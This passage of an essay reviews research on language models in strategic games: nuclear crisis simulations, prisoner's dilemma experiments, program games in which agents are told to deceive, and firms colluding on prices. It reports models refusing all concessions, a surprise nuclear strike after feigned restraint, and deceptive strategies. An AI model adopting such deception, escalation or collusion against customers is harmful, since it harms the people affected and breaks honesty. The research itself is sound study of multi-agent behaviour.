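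Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. To calm a crisis, the models did no more than return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The design may also have played a part, since every game ended with a winner and a loser, and a player focused only on winning has little reason to accept a settlement that leaves both sides better off than war. Payne didn't rank the three models by ability, so the simulation doesn't show whether stronger models fight less.

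### Knowing the other player

The leaders in these crises also had to predict each other's next move. Claude did this well in games without a deadline, with an average error of 85 points on a scale that ran up to 1,000 for all-out war. It won all of those games and exploited what it knew about its opponents. Across the tournament, conflicts escalated faster when both sides were highly credible. So in this game, understanding the opponent and believing its signals didn't bring peace.

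Predictions were less reliable near a deadline. In one game GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not carrying out its threats. An opponent's past behaviour is a poor guide to its final moves if it has more to gain by acting differently then.

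Remembering more of the past can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested six models in a prisoner's dilemma, without letting them reason in writing, and varied how many past rounds they could see. Five cooperated at least 93% of the time regardless of the length of the history. The sixth, GPT-OSS-20B, cooperated 99% of the time with one round of history but only 25% with 80 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and stronger model from the same family, cooperated in every round when it could see any history.

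Reading an opponent's program can show a player what the opponent will do in situations that haven't arisen yet. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can understand such programs. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the experimenters replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

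They then had copies of one model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten rounds, and in each round the two programs played a whole ten-move game. A program could read its opponent's code as it played, and the model could study the opponent's previous program before writing the next. The instructions gave each agent one of three goals:

- maximise its own score;
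- maximise its score without deceiving or exploiting the other player;
- maximise its score, using deception where that helps.

The agents that avoided deception lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, and the deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to calculate which kind would spread if more successful kinds became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest kind or the deceptive kind could take over and remain stable, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting coins, and a player lost 2 points whenever the other player took a coin of their colour. In this game, the agents that simply maximised their score always took over.

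This is encouraging for the idea that agents can cooperate by reading each other's code, but the programs used that ability less than one might expect. They examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many ended up copying the opponent's last move. That kind of cooperation depends on repeated play, which ordinary agents have too, rather than on the commitment that distinguishes program games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a 2020 experiment by Hutter in which learning agents that were transparent to each other failed to reach cooperative equilibria. All the programs came from one model, so the study can't show whether a stronger programmer would cooperate more.

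### Differences between developers

How much a model cooperates may depend more on its developer than on its ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different companies played competitive games in much the same way, but their cooperation rates differed by a factor of up to 48. Four of Anthropic's strongest models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while two of OpenAI's newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. The company that trained a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, generation or reasoning ability did.

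If that holds generally, researchers who compare a few models can easily mistake a difference in training for an effect of ability. The result also fits the orthogonality thesis, since models of similar skill behaved very differently. Models that usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma demanded about as much in negotiations as models that rarely cooperated, so a cooperative model might still make demands that its opponent can't accept.

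*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that models tended to cooperate instead of settling into a Nash equilibrium when the prompt described a non-zero-sum game with several rounds. In one of the games, Cournot competition, firms decide how much to produce. They cooperate by keeping output low and prices high, which benefits the firms and harms their customers. According to the paper, the results depend on the prompt, the context and the exact model.

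*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes checking for this by keeping the payoffs fixed while changing how the prompt describes the player, the game and the past. Its example uses 30 separate runs for each version of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, far more than most of the studies above used.

These models all learned from human writing too, including decades of research on the prisoner's dilemma. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) calls the two choices green and brown so that models are less likely to recognise the game. That may stop a model from giving a textbook answer, but it can't remove habits learned from human stories about trust, revenge and war. A model might escalate a nuclear crisis partly because crises in fiction tend to escalate. An agent with a different origin might not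 share these habits.

Some of the prompts also supplied the goal. Payne and Alloui-Cros told their models to maximise their total score, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told theirs whether to deceive. Such experiments can show how a model pursues a goal but not which goals powerful agents would have. The stakes were also imaginary. A model that loses a simulated city loses nothing it needs for any later purpose, so it has less reason to avoid a ruinous war than an agent that would lose real resources.

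Even a reliable trend among these models might not continue up to the limits of physics. Suppose a weak agent contributes to a common pot out of habit, and a somewhat stronger one works out that it can earn more by contributing nothing. A much stronger agent might design a binding agreement under which everyone contributes. Cooperation would then fall and later rise as ability grew, and an experiment that compared only the first two agents would suggest that intelligence leads to conflict. Cooperation could also rise and later fall, if agents that cooperate in simple games become able to win a war so quickly that they no longer need each other's cooperation.
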